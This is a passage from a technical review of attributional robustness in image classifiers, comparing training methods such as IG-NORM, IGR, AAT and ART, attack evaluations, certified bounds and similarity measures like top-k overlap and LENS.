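An ℓ1 distance, like any ℓp distance, depends on the overall scale of a map, which is removed when a heat map is normalised for display. Doubling every score in the earlier map (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) gives (10, 8, 6, 4, 2), which has the same order, top k and direction but is at an ℓ1 distance of 15 from the original. The scrambled map (4, 5, 1, 2, 3), for which τ is only 0.2, is at a distance of 6. A loss built on this distance therefore penalises the harmless change two and a half times as much as the harmful one. The ℓ2 distance has the same problem, with values of 7.4 and 3.2. Training can also lower the loss by shrinking all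 maps, without making them more stable.

For small budgets, IG-NORM mainly penalises the size of the gradient and hardly measures its change. Along a short line the gradient is nearly constant, so IGᵢ(x, x + δ) ≈ δᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation sets every |δᵢ| to ε, which makes the penalty approximately ε‖∇S‖₁. Apart from the difference between score and loss, this is the gradient penalty that label-only adversarial training already applies. For a linear network, the saliency map never changes, but the IG-NORM penalty is still ε‖w‖₁.

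That would explain why IG-NORM and TRADES had almost the same Kendall's τ under attack (0.51 and 0.50) in Wang and Kong's 2024 comparison on CIFAR-10, for integrated gradients without smoothing. The explanation is untested, and the linear approximation is rough at realistic perturbation budgets.

The choice of baseline adds another mismatch. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) equates IG(x, x + δ) with the difference between the attribution maps of x and x + δ computed from a black image. Completeness guarantees this for the sums of the scores but not for individual pixels. For example, suppose S = x₁x₂ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). With a zero baseline, both points have the map (0.5, 0.5), but integrated gradients from the first point to the second are (0.75, −0.75), so the IG-NORM penalty is 1.5.

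### Penalties on direction

Wang and Kong's 2022 answer to the scale problem is the integrated gradient regulariser (IGR), which replaces the ℓ1 norm with cosine similarity. It adds to the classification loss the term

λ × [ 1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x + δ)) ]

Both maps now use the same fixed baseline. Doubling a map adds nothing to the loss, and the scrambled map above adds 0.09λ. In the 2024 comparison, IGR reached a τ of 0.78, while IG-NORM and TRADES reached about 0.5. This is the best evidence that adding a term for the map can substantially improve on training for labels alone, although it comes from the team that designed IGR.

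Ivankay and colleagues measure the difference between two attribution maps as d = (1 − r)/2, where r is Pearson's correlation. This correlation is the cosine similarity of the maps after subtracting each map's mean, so it ignores constant shifts as well as changes of scale. Subtracting the mean matters for maps without negative scores. For example, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and its reverse have a cosine similarity of 0.64, but their correlation is −1, which gives the largest possible penalty. Integrated gradients have scores of both signs, so the two measures are usually closer for them.

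The *FAR* experiments use integrated gradients on five datasets, with an ℓ∞ attack on the top-k features. Each cell gives top-k overlap followed by Kendall's τ.

| Data (ε, k) | Standard | Label-only | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, 50) | 0.43, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1, 50) | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.03, 100) | 0.17, −0.02 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.86, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.71 |
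| GTSRB, traffic signs (0.03, 100) | 0.39, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.84, 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet (0.01, 300) | 0.08, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.79 |

AdvAAT improved overlap on every dataset compared with label-only training. The gain in τ was large on MNIST but only 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Restricted ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with fewer labels). On CIFAR-10, AdvAAT was also much less accurate on clean images, at 72.2%, compared with 80.3% for label-only training and 89.9% for standard training.

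AAT also produced networks with stable maps but almost no protection for their labels. On Restricted ImageNet its overlap was 0.91, but a PGD attack on the labels cut its accuracy from 88.4% to 0.02%. On MNIST, Levine and colleagues' label-trained network had protected labels but unstable maps, so neither property seems to imply the other.

However, part of AAT's score may come from how the attack works. The search stops as soon as the label changes, which may take only a step or two on a network whose labels change so easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because AdvAAT kept 61.1% accuracy under the label attack on the same data and had an overlap of 0.90.

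Ivankay and colleagues found that results also vary with the random initial weights, which few comparisons control for. For saliency maps on MNIST, the label-trained network had an overlap of 0.40 with one uniform initialisation and 0.11 with a normal one, at nearly the same accuracy. With the same two initialisations, AAT had overlaps of 0.33 and 0.36. The gap of 0.29 from initialisation alone is larger than most of the gains in the table, so small differences between methods are unreliable without repeated runs. The table does average three runs per method, with different data splits and random seeds.

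### Tying the map to the image

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, by Singh and colleagues, takes an indirect route. Its method, ART, trains the gradient to resemble the image. A small perturbation barely changes the image, so a gradient that closely follows the image can't change much either. In symbols, with g for the gradient of the correct label's score, the triangle inequality gives

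‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

and the right-hand side is at most twice the largest distance between gradient and image within the budget, plus ε.

Training does not minimise this distance directly. It uses a triplet loss, which pulls one item towards an anchor and pushes another away. With c(g) = 1 − cos(g, x) for the cosine distance from the image, g_y for the gradient of the correct label's score and g_r for that of the highest-scoring wrong label, the loss is

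log(1 + exp(c(g_y) − c(g_r)))

ART's loss falls when the correct label's gradient looks more like the image and the wrong label's gradient looks less like it. A three-step search finds the perturbation that maximises this loss, and training then minimises it together with the classification loss on the perturbed image. ART needs only plain gradients, so it takes much less compute than training with losses that contain integrated gradients.

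The triangle argument also works for angles, but it gives a strong guarantee only when each gradient is very closely aligned with its image. If both gradients lie at 45 degrees to their images (a cosine similarity of 0.71), the argument still allows a right angle between them (a cosine similarity of zero). Alignment isn't necessary for stability either, since a linear network has a perfectly stable saliency map however little its weights resemble any image. The case for ART is therefore mostly experimental.

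Singh and colleagues attacked integrated gradients with the ℓ∞ top-k attack at ε = 8/255. These are their results, again with overlap first and τ second:

| Data | Standard | Label-only | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3%, 0.49 | 69.0%, 0.72 | 92.9%, 0.92 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 60.4%, 0.57 | 39.7%, 0.56 | 61.4%, 0.73 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 68.7%, 0.76 | 86.1%, 0.88 | 92.0%, 0.89 |
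| Flower photographs | 38.2%, 0.56 | 80.8%, 0.84 | 79.8%, 0.85 |

ART's gain was largest on CIFAR-10, and it persisted when the attack targeted a chosen map, where the overlap was 70.6% for ART and 31.8% for label-only training. On the flower photographs, ART gained nothing, and its accuracy under a label attack was 33.1%, less than half the label-trained network's 69.9%. On the house numbers, unusually, label-only training produced a worse overlap than standard training.

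Two rival papers criticise ART's dependence on brightness. Ivankay and colleagues note that a black pixel contributes nothing to the cosine with the image, whatever its gradient, so ART gets no training signal from most of an MNIST image. In their tests, ART reached an overlap of 0.52 on MNIST, the same as label-only training. Sarkar and colleagues object that pulling the gradient towards bright pixels misplaces the attribution when the object is darker than its surroundings.

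Although ART's gradient maps resemble the image, they remain informative about the network in one respect, because they are still its true gradients. ART changes the network itself, making it respond more to the pixels in bright areas. The maps also located objects better. Singh and colleagues drew a box around the high scores of gradient maps for bird photographs and counted a success when the overlap with the true box was at least half. The success rate was 82.7% for ART, 66.7% for label-only training and 50.2% for standard training. Locating the bird is useful, but it does not establish that the network used the whole bird to identify the species.

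### Weighting labels and pixels

Sarkar and colleagues criticise IG-NORM for ignoring the attributions for wrong labels and for treating a given change the same at important and unimportant pixels. They add one term to address each problem.

The class-aware term turns each map into a probability distribution over pixels with a softmax, a function that makes all values positive and scales them to add up to one. Write P_y for the distribution of the correct label, P_r for that of the most likely wrong label and U for the uniform distribution. The term is

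KL(U ‖ P_r) − KL(U ‖ P_y)

Minimising it spreads the wrong label's attribution evenly and concentrates the correct label's attribution on a few pixels.

The pixel-weighted term penalises a change Δ in a pixel's attribution a by |Δ| if Δ and a have opposite signs, and by |aΔ| if they have the same sign. Because these are attributions for a probability, a is normally far below 1, so the term only lightly penalises changes that reinforce the original map. For example, if a = 0.04, the penalty is 0.005 for a fall of 0.005 and 0.0002 for a rise of the same size. However, the penalty is weighted by importance only for changes that reinforce the map. A fall of 0.005 gets the same penalty at a crucial pixel as at a marginal one, which is hard to reconcile with the second complaint.

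On four datasets, the two terms together beat Chen and colleagues' method on both measures. Median overlap rose from 72.5% to 81.0% on MNIST, from 72.1% to 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST, from 74.0% to 77.2% on traffic signs and from 66.3% to 69.5% on flowers. Training took at most 20% to 25% longer. On MNIST, the class-aware term alone gave about half of the gain in overlap (reaching 76.6%) and the pixel-weighted term alone gave nearly two thirds (77.9%). The class-aware term improved overlap even though it never compares two maps and, like ART, only shapes the maps of perturbed images.

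### Network architecture matters more than the loss

Several headline comparisons in these papers compare one method on a large network with another on a small one. In Sarkar and colleagues' results for a small residual network on flowers, IG-SUM-NORM reached an overlap of 66.3%, against 55.9% for label-only training, so the attribution loss gained about ten points. The table of results for ART lists the same 66.3% beside 80.8% for label-only training on a much larger network, which makes the attribution loss appear harmful.

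| Overlap on flower photographs | Small residual network | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| Label-only training | 55.9% | 80.8% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 66.3% | not reported |
| ART | not reported | 79.8% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 69.5% | 95.5% |

Moving to the larger network adds 25 to 30 points in every row that has both figures, more than any attribution term adds to label-only training within a column. The 95.5% also can't be compared directly with the ART figures, because Sarkar and colleagues report medians and the ART figures are averages. If a few images do very badly, the average is much lower than the median. The lead over ART may be real, but its size is uncertain.

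Readers also cannot combine the CIFAR-10 results into a ranking. Under label-only training, τ for integrated gradients is 0.50 in Wang and Kong's test, 0.66 in *FAR* and 0.72 in the ART experiments. Because these baselines differ, the 0.78 for IGR and the 0.92 for ART do not show that ART is the better method.

### Penalising curvature without an attack

Running an attack inside the training loop takes a lot of compute, but a crude attack may be enough. Singh and colleagues varied the number of search steps for ART and found no further benefit beyond three.

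Curvature penalties limit the worst-case change in the gradient without searching for the perturbation that causes it. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. If κ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, then ‖Hδ‖ ≤ κ‖δ‖ for every δ, so lowering κ lowers this bound. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang et al., 2020) takes this approach by adding a penalty on the curvature of the network's loss surface to ordinary training. The argument is local, because κ at the training image does not limit the curvature a little further away, where an attack run during training can find a sharp bend.

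A low κ is also an imperfect target, because a reader sees the direction of the gradient g, and the angle through which it turns depends on the ratio ‖Hδ‖/‖g‖. If ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖Hδ‖ = 0.1, the gradient turns by at most about 6 degrees. Scaling down the network's score lowers κ but leaves this angle unchanged. Joo and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* and proposed a penalty that combines the ℓ2 distance between neighbouring gradients with their cosine distance. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and a 100-label subset of ImageNet.

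### Stability from the learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (ICML 2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that explicit penalties may be unnecessary. They use ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, with a learning rate close to the highest at which training still works.

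Gradient descent with a large learning rate can settle only where the loss is flat as a function of the weights. If the loss in one weight θ is ½kθ², where k is the curvature, a step with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηk)θ. When k is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training diverges.

Flatness in the weights then has to carry over to the pixels. The link is the first layer, which multiplies the image by a weight matrix W. Let v be the gradient of the score with respect to this layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights has length ‖v‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the image is at most ‖W‖‖v‖ long. Hence

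‖∇ₓS‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W S‖

so a score that reacts little to the weights also reacts little to the image. For log-probabilities, most of the curvature in the image comes from products of such gradients, so small gradients also mean low curvature.

The paper's proposition is that, under certain assumptions, a larger learning rate leads to lower expected input curvature. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it compares only upper limits on the curvature. Suppose the limit is 10 at a small learning rate and 5 at a large one. The true curvatures could be 0.5 and 4, which are within those limits, and the larger rate would then have increased the curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that the gap between limit and curvature shrinks as the rate grows, but this doesn't rule out the example, where the gap shrinks from 9.5 to 1. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the effect,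 but experiments are needed to establish it.

They measured how far an attack could turn the gradient by scaling the gradient maps from before and after the attack to length one and taking the distance between them. A distance of 0.61 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and 0.10 to about 0.995. The main test used ImageNette, which has ten labels, and two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes them together. Each cell gives the ResNet-50 figure first.

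| Training method | Accuracy | Change under attack (lower is better) | Passes through the network per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77%, 67% | 0.61, 0.11 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| High learning rate | 83%, 73% | 0.10, 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Label-only adversarial training | 78%, 68% | 0.21, 0.08 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84%, 74% | 0.11, 0.08 | 1 forward, 2 backward with second derivatives |
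| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79%, 66% | 0.30, 0.10 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75%, 63% | 0.10, 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Smooth activation after training | 10%, 59% | 0.00, 0.06 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is adversarial training that perturbs the weights instead of the image. Penalising the input gradient did about as well as using a high learning rate, but training took roughly four times as long.

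Replacing ReLU with a smooth function after training made ResNet-50's attribution maps perfectly stable but left its accuracy no better than guessing. This is a problem for Dombrowski and colleagues' proposal to compute the map on a smoothed copy of the network and the prediction on the original, because the map would describe a copy that can no longer classify. The severity of the problem depends on how much smoothing a given network tolerates, and the transformer lost only eight points of accuracy.

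The comparison with adversarial training is weaker evidence for a high learning rate than it appears. The training budget ε was 0.0001 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the transformer, far below the 8/255 (about 0.03) common in the earlier studies. All the other methods also used the low learning rate, 0.005 instead of 0.5 for ResNet-50, because several diverged at higher rates. The low rate reduced accuracy by six points, which makes it a weak baseline, so the experiment is also evidence that too low a learning rate makes attribution maps fragile.

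The attack was also small. It could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1, on images scaled so that each pixel value has a standard deviation of 1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so its typical ℓ2 length is about 388, and the attack could change it by at most about a quarter of one percent of that length.

On CIFAR-10 the ranking changed. For gradient maps of a ResNet-18, the change under attack was 0.35 at the low learning rate, 0.24 at the high one and 0.18 with adversarial training. The gradient penalty increased it to 0.57. For integrated gradients, the change was slightly larger at the high learning rate (0.14) than at the low one (0.11), while adversarial training reduced it to 0.07. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test IG-NORM, IGR or any other loss that compares attribution maps, so it is unclear how much such a loss would help beyond a well-chosen learning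 rate.

### Attention maps do not follow the same rule

Many people read a transformer's attention weights directly as importance scores, which gives another kind of attribution map. A softmax in each layer produces these weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch.

Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so how far they can move depends on how concentrated they can become. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread and is highest when they are all equal. No attack can change a layer's weights much if they must stay close to equal, but if the layer can put nearly all its weight on one patch, an attack may be able to switch it to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change falls as the lowest attainable entropy rises. High learning rates, which steady gradient maps, lower that entropy and so allow larger changes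 in attention maps. The proof considers every set of weights that the entropy limit allows, including any that no perturbation of size ε can produce, so an actual attack may cause a smaller change.

The ImageNette results are partly consistent with this. With a high learning rate, the change under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.35 for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, but stayed at 0.14 for the last layer's weights. Label-only adversarial training brought both figures slightly below their original values, to 0.10, but attention was close to uniform, so the maps were stable because they barely distinguished one part of the image from another. The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10, where the high learning rate cut the change in last-layer weights from 0.91 to almost zero.

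Mehrpanah and colleagues then replaced the softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to one. In this network, the high learning rate lowered the change for rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and for last-layer weights from 0.47 to 0.33. They conclude that normalisation had blocked the benefit. However, both improved figures were still worse than those of the plain softmax network at a low learning rate. They present the replacement as a test of the mechanism, not a finished defence.

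### The scale of the experiments

The records that these papers claimed between 2019 and 2022 are out of date, but some of their limits on scale remain. Most of the attribution-targeted results come from images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, or from a small set of flower photographs at 128 × 128. The largest tests used Restricted ImageNet and the 100-label subset. Ivankay and colleagues used six data-centre GPUs and started from conventionally trained networks instead of training from scratch.

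The high learning rate makes it unnecessary to compute second derivatives, but Mehrpanah and colleagues worked with only ten labels and with networks trained from scratch. They name full ImageNet and pretrained transformers as open problems. Pretrained models are especially difficult for this approach because people who download them can't choose the learning rate used in pretraining.

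## Why a measured defence is not a proof

Every similarity figure for the training methods above was measured under a specific attack. IGR's τ of 0.78, for example, comes from one attack with a particular number of steps, set of starting points and target. A stronger attack might lower τ. Researchers who defend predicted labels have repeatedly run into this problem, and it is the main argument for certificates.

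### An upper bound and a lower bound

For one image x, one network and one attribution map g, a defender wants to know the worst-case similarity

s* = min over allowed δ of sim(g(x), g(x + δ))

No search can check every perturbation that stays within the budget and keeps the label, because there are infinitely many. In a deep network, the similarity between the original and perturbed attributions can also have many separate local minima, so a search may miss the lowest one.

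An attack returns one allowed perturbation. The minimum can't be higher than the similarity at that perturbation, so the attack's result a is an upper bound on s*. It can overstate the worst-case similarity but never understate it. A certificate proves that the similarity is at least c for every allowed perturbation, which makes c a lower bound:

c ≤ s* ≤ a

Suppose an attack reduces the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed attribution maps to 0.75, and a certificate proves that the similarity cannot fall below 0.40 for the same image, map, norm and budget. The worst case then lies between 0.40 and 0.75. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound to 0.55, for example, and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound. Without the certificate, the only lower bound is the smallest value cosine similarity can take, which is −1 for maps with scores of both signs, and further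 attacks cannot raise it.

Upper bounds can't reliably rank defences either. If the lowest scores that attacks find are 0.78 for one network and 0.50 for another, the true lowest scores could be 0.20 and 0.45. The first network would then look better only because the attack worked badly on it.

Attacks can also expose a false certificate, since a similarity below 0.40 in the example would mean an error in the proof, its assumptions or the code. Wang and Kong checked their bounds this way on MNIST, attacking every input 20 times for each combination of settings. This gave 200,000 attacked images per combination, and none broke the bound. Passing such a check doesn't confirm a bound, because the attacks may be too weak.

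### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences meant to protect predicted labels, all from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the attacker has no useful gradient to follow but harmful perturbations still exist.

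For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, the output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows the derivative stays where it started, although a slightly larger step would change the output. Randomness at test time and very long chains of computation can also make the search fail.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around these obstacles, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation budgets. Five of the seven, used on their own, kept an accuracy of 5% or less. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not invalidate the original paper's claims. This matters here because most attribution-targeted training uses the same min-max scheme.

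Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random search finds harmful perturbations that a gradient-based attack misses. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject this inference in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the list does not cover every case.

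An adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence, is a better safeguard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that testing with non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, since existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail on a new one for uninteresting reasons. Adaptive testing by a defence's own authors also has a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

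*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion. It presents a tool that searches combinations of reusable attack components, and compares it with AutoAttack, the standard automated test, on 24 defences. For ten models, the tool produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the others, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's or stronger. AutoAttack therefore badly overestimated the robustness of some of the defences, and its results alone were not enough to identify which ones.

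All of these studies attacked labels. They show that defenders often overestimate their own defences, but not how many attribution defences would fail under similar scrutiny.

### Where attribution attacks can fall short

Attribution attacks on ReLU networks face the same obstacle as in the rounding example, even without a defence, so they search for perturbations on a Softplus copy of the network. But the copy and the original may bend in slightly different places, and the search can then miss a perturbation that would work on the original. A high similarity after the attack may therefore be due to the substitution rather than the defence.

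The randomness in smoothed attributions can obscure the direction that an attacker should take. Wang and Kong computed their proved bounds from 100,000 random samples per image, but attacked a map averaged over only 300, which is a noisy estimate of the smoothed map.

An evaluation can also mislead when the attack targets one measure and the paper reports another. Suppose an attack on the top 2 features turns the map (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) into (2.9, 2.8, 3.1, 3, 1). The two highest-scoring features are now the third and the fourth, so top-2 overlap is zero and the attack has succeeded completely. The cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.95. Someone who saw only that figure might call the map robust, although nobody had tried to lower it.

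The number of starting points matters because a gradient-based search usually ends in the nearest low point. If a random start has a 5% chance of leading to the worst one, a search with three starts, a common setting, misses it 86% of the time, and a search with twenty misses it 36% of the time.

Results for one norm do not carry over to another at the same ε. On MNIST, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can turn a single pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

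A test result for one attribution method may not hold for others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A defence can also help one method and harm another. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) measured top-k overlap under random noise on ImageNet for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised the overlap for DeepLIFT from 0.29 to 0.56, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.17 for gradient maps.

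### Does a defence need a certificate?

Wang and Kong argue that the field urgently needs certified defences, because the training methods improve robustness only empirically and can't rule out a larger change within the budget. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, and it is correct about the training methods. But as Anani and colleagues point out, Levine and colleagues had already proved a bound on top-k overlap in 2019, so Wang and Kong were mistaken in believing that theirs was the first theoretical guarantee for attribution robustness.

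One reply is that strong adaptive testing is good enough in practice. Adversarial training has survived such testing, which supports this, and many uses don't depend on the worst case. A hospital that worries about sensor noise needs to know how maps behave under typical noise, which it can measure directly. The reply is weaker where someone might manipulate the input on purpose. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the defender then has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

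The reliability of tests also depends on how good the attacks are, and there is reason to doubt the attacks on attribution maps. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues to target a measure of their own, but the rewritten attack did less damage by that measure than the original. It must therefore have missed more harmful perturbations that the original attack had found within the same budget. Kamath and colleagues conclude that attacks on their measure may need fundamentally different ideas.

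A certificate also covers only its stated norm and budget. To cover the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 that Ivankay and colleagues used on MNIST, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 8.4, and the largest budget in Wang and Kong's MNIST results is 1.0. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists attacks on certified defences of labels, including the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues. To succeed against a correct proof, such attacks have to work outside its assumptions, for instance with a change that looks natural to people but exceeds the budget.

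A certificate may guarantee little even within its budget. A cosine similarity of 0.40 allows an angle of up to 66 degrees between the original and perturbed maps, and readers cannot tell from a single number for the whole image which pixels to trust. Many certificates also rely on random sampling and hold only with a stated probability.

Attacks are enough to find weak defences, and they work for any network, norm or measure. But claiming that no perturbation within a budget can change the map beyond some limit requires a proof, because attacks give only upper bounds on robustness. Wang and Kong are right about this second claim, though a certificate that covers a small budget or gives a low bound may be of little use to someone reading the map.

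### When the measure exaggerates the damage

Both attacks and certificates may be measuring the wrong thing. Top-k overlap treats a one-pixel shift the same as a jump to the other side of the image. Kamath and colleagues argue that this makes attribution maps look more fragile than they are.

Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), tolerates small shifts. Let P be the set of the k highest-scoring pixels before the attack, Q the corresponding set after it, and N(P) the set of all pixels at most w rows and w columns away from some pixel in P. Then

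w-LENS-precision = |N(P) ∩ Q| / k

With w = 0, LENS-precision is ordinary top-k overlap. Another measure, recall, swaps the roles of P and Q. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues reduced the top-k overlap of integrated gradients to about 40%, while LENS-precision with w = 1 stayed above 90%. Most of the new top pixels were therefore next to old ones.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that random noise can look like a strong attack when top-k overlap is the measure. They perturbed each image with its own random noise, and then repeated the test with a single noise pattern for all images:

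| Top-k overlap, integrated gradients | Budget (ℓ∞) | Separate noise | Same noise for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 8/255 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Flower photographs | 8/255 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Noise did considerable damage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the budgets are large, and little on the other two datasets. The deliberate attack was clearly stronger than noise, even on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table is good evidence that a low overlap alone does not imply manipulation.

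LENS can err in the opposite direction. It can never be lower than top-k overlap, since widening the neighbourhood only adds pixels that count as matches. For ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues use k = 1,000 and w = 3, so each top pixel has a neighbourhood of 49 pixels in an image of about 50,000. If the top pixels in two unrelated maps were scattered at random, about 60% would match, compared with 2% for ordinary overlap. Real maps are more concentrated, which lowers the chance level, but a LENS score of 0.7 or 0.8 on ImageNet is less impressive than it appears.

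They also asked people to compare maps of original flower photographs with maps of perturbed versions. They reported that 70.37% of the answers agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k overlap. However, they counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. They counted an answer for LENS if the person said that the maps were the same, that they differed but both suited the image, or that the perturbed map was better. A preference for the perturbed map is little evidence that the two maps are close, so the survey is weak support for LENS.

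The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the ImageNet noise test, adversarial training lowered the top-k overlap of integrated gradients but slightly raised their LENS-recall, from 0.71 to 0.73. Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones. The ImageNet evidence for this comes from random noise, not an attack. Ivankay and colleagues tested an attack on Restricted ImageNet and found that label-only training greatly improved top-k overlap.

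This criticism matters less for certificates than for attack results. Because LENS is never lower than top-k overlap, a proof that the overlap stays above 0.40 also proves that LENS does. The certificate may understate the similarity a reader sees, but it remains valid. A high LENS score after an attack on top-k overlap gives no such guarantee, because the attack was not designed to lower LENS.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, question the inputs instead of the measure. A network may give quite different scores to two images that look alike to a person, and a change in the map could then be justified. They therefore compare maps only for nearby images whose score for the predicted label differs by at most a set amount, and take the average distance between the maps. They aim to reveal weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network.

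That aim suits a comparison of attribution methods but not a defence that changes the network. An average also doesn't show the rare bad case that an attacker would choose. Unstable scores can't explain every case of fragile maps, because the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues produced arbitrary maps while barely changing the network's output.

### A certified prediction does not certify its explanation

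Methods for certifying labels are more mature than methods for certifying attribution maps, but Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a large class of checks on predictions can't certify the maps. The class contains everything that one can compute from a model's inputs, correct labels and outputs on the data used for certification. It includes accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, which measures how often a model that outputs a set of possible labels includes the correct one.

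The proof uses a feature v that is always zero in the certification data. One model has the score x₁ and another has the score x₁ + 3v. Their outputs are identical on that data, so every check in the class gives the same result for both. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 3), and if v becomes nonzero after deployment, their predictions also differ. In the paper's simulation of such a pair, the predictions were identical during certification, but accuracy after deployment was 0.82 for one model and 0.41 for the other.

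The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not establish that they are common. A second theorem covers features that are nearly always zero, where the checks on predictions differ only slightly but the gradients remain far apart.

Shakhovska and colleagues also say that the theorem covers certified robustness of labels, but the proof does not establish this. A robustness certificate covers every point near an input, including points with nonzero v that never occur in the data. At x₁ = 1 and v = 0, the first model's label stays the same within a radius of 1, and the second's only within a radius of 0.32, so an exact robustness certificate would differ between the two models.

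The conclusion still holds for certified labels, but for a different reason. Take the earlier rippled score x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁), with a positive score meaning one label and a negative score the other. The ripple is so small that the label provably stays the same within a radius of 1.4 around (1, 1). Yet the gradient changes from (11, 1) to (0, 1) over tiny distances, so the label is certified over a wide region in which the map is extremely unstable.

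The paper's experiments use a looser kind of "explanation certificate". It is mostly a limit on how far a model's overall attribution profile has drifted from a reference, and a drift of up to 0.20 is acceptable. The experiments measure this drift but do not prove a bound on it for every perturbation within a budget.

Shakhovska and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They simulated an attacker who plants a rare cue in up to 80% of the widely forwarded training messages and later adds it to other messages. The share of the attacker's messages that the model classified as widely forwarded rose from 28% to 88%. Conformal coverage stayed at its target of 0.90, and validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the cue made the task easier.

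The drift of the attribution profile did rise, from 0.10 to 0.18, and it correlated with the success of the attack (0.79). This supports the claim that explanations carry information that accuracy and coverage lack. But 0.18 is below the limit of 0.20 that the paper uses on the same messages, so the model would have passed the explanation check too.

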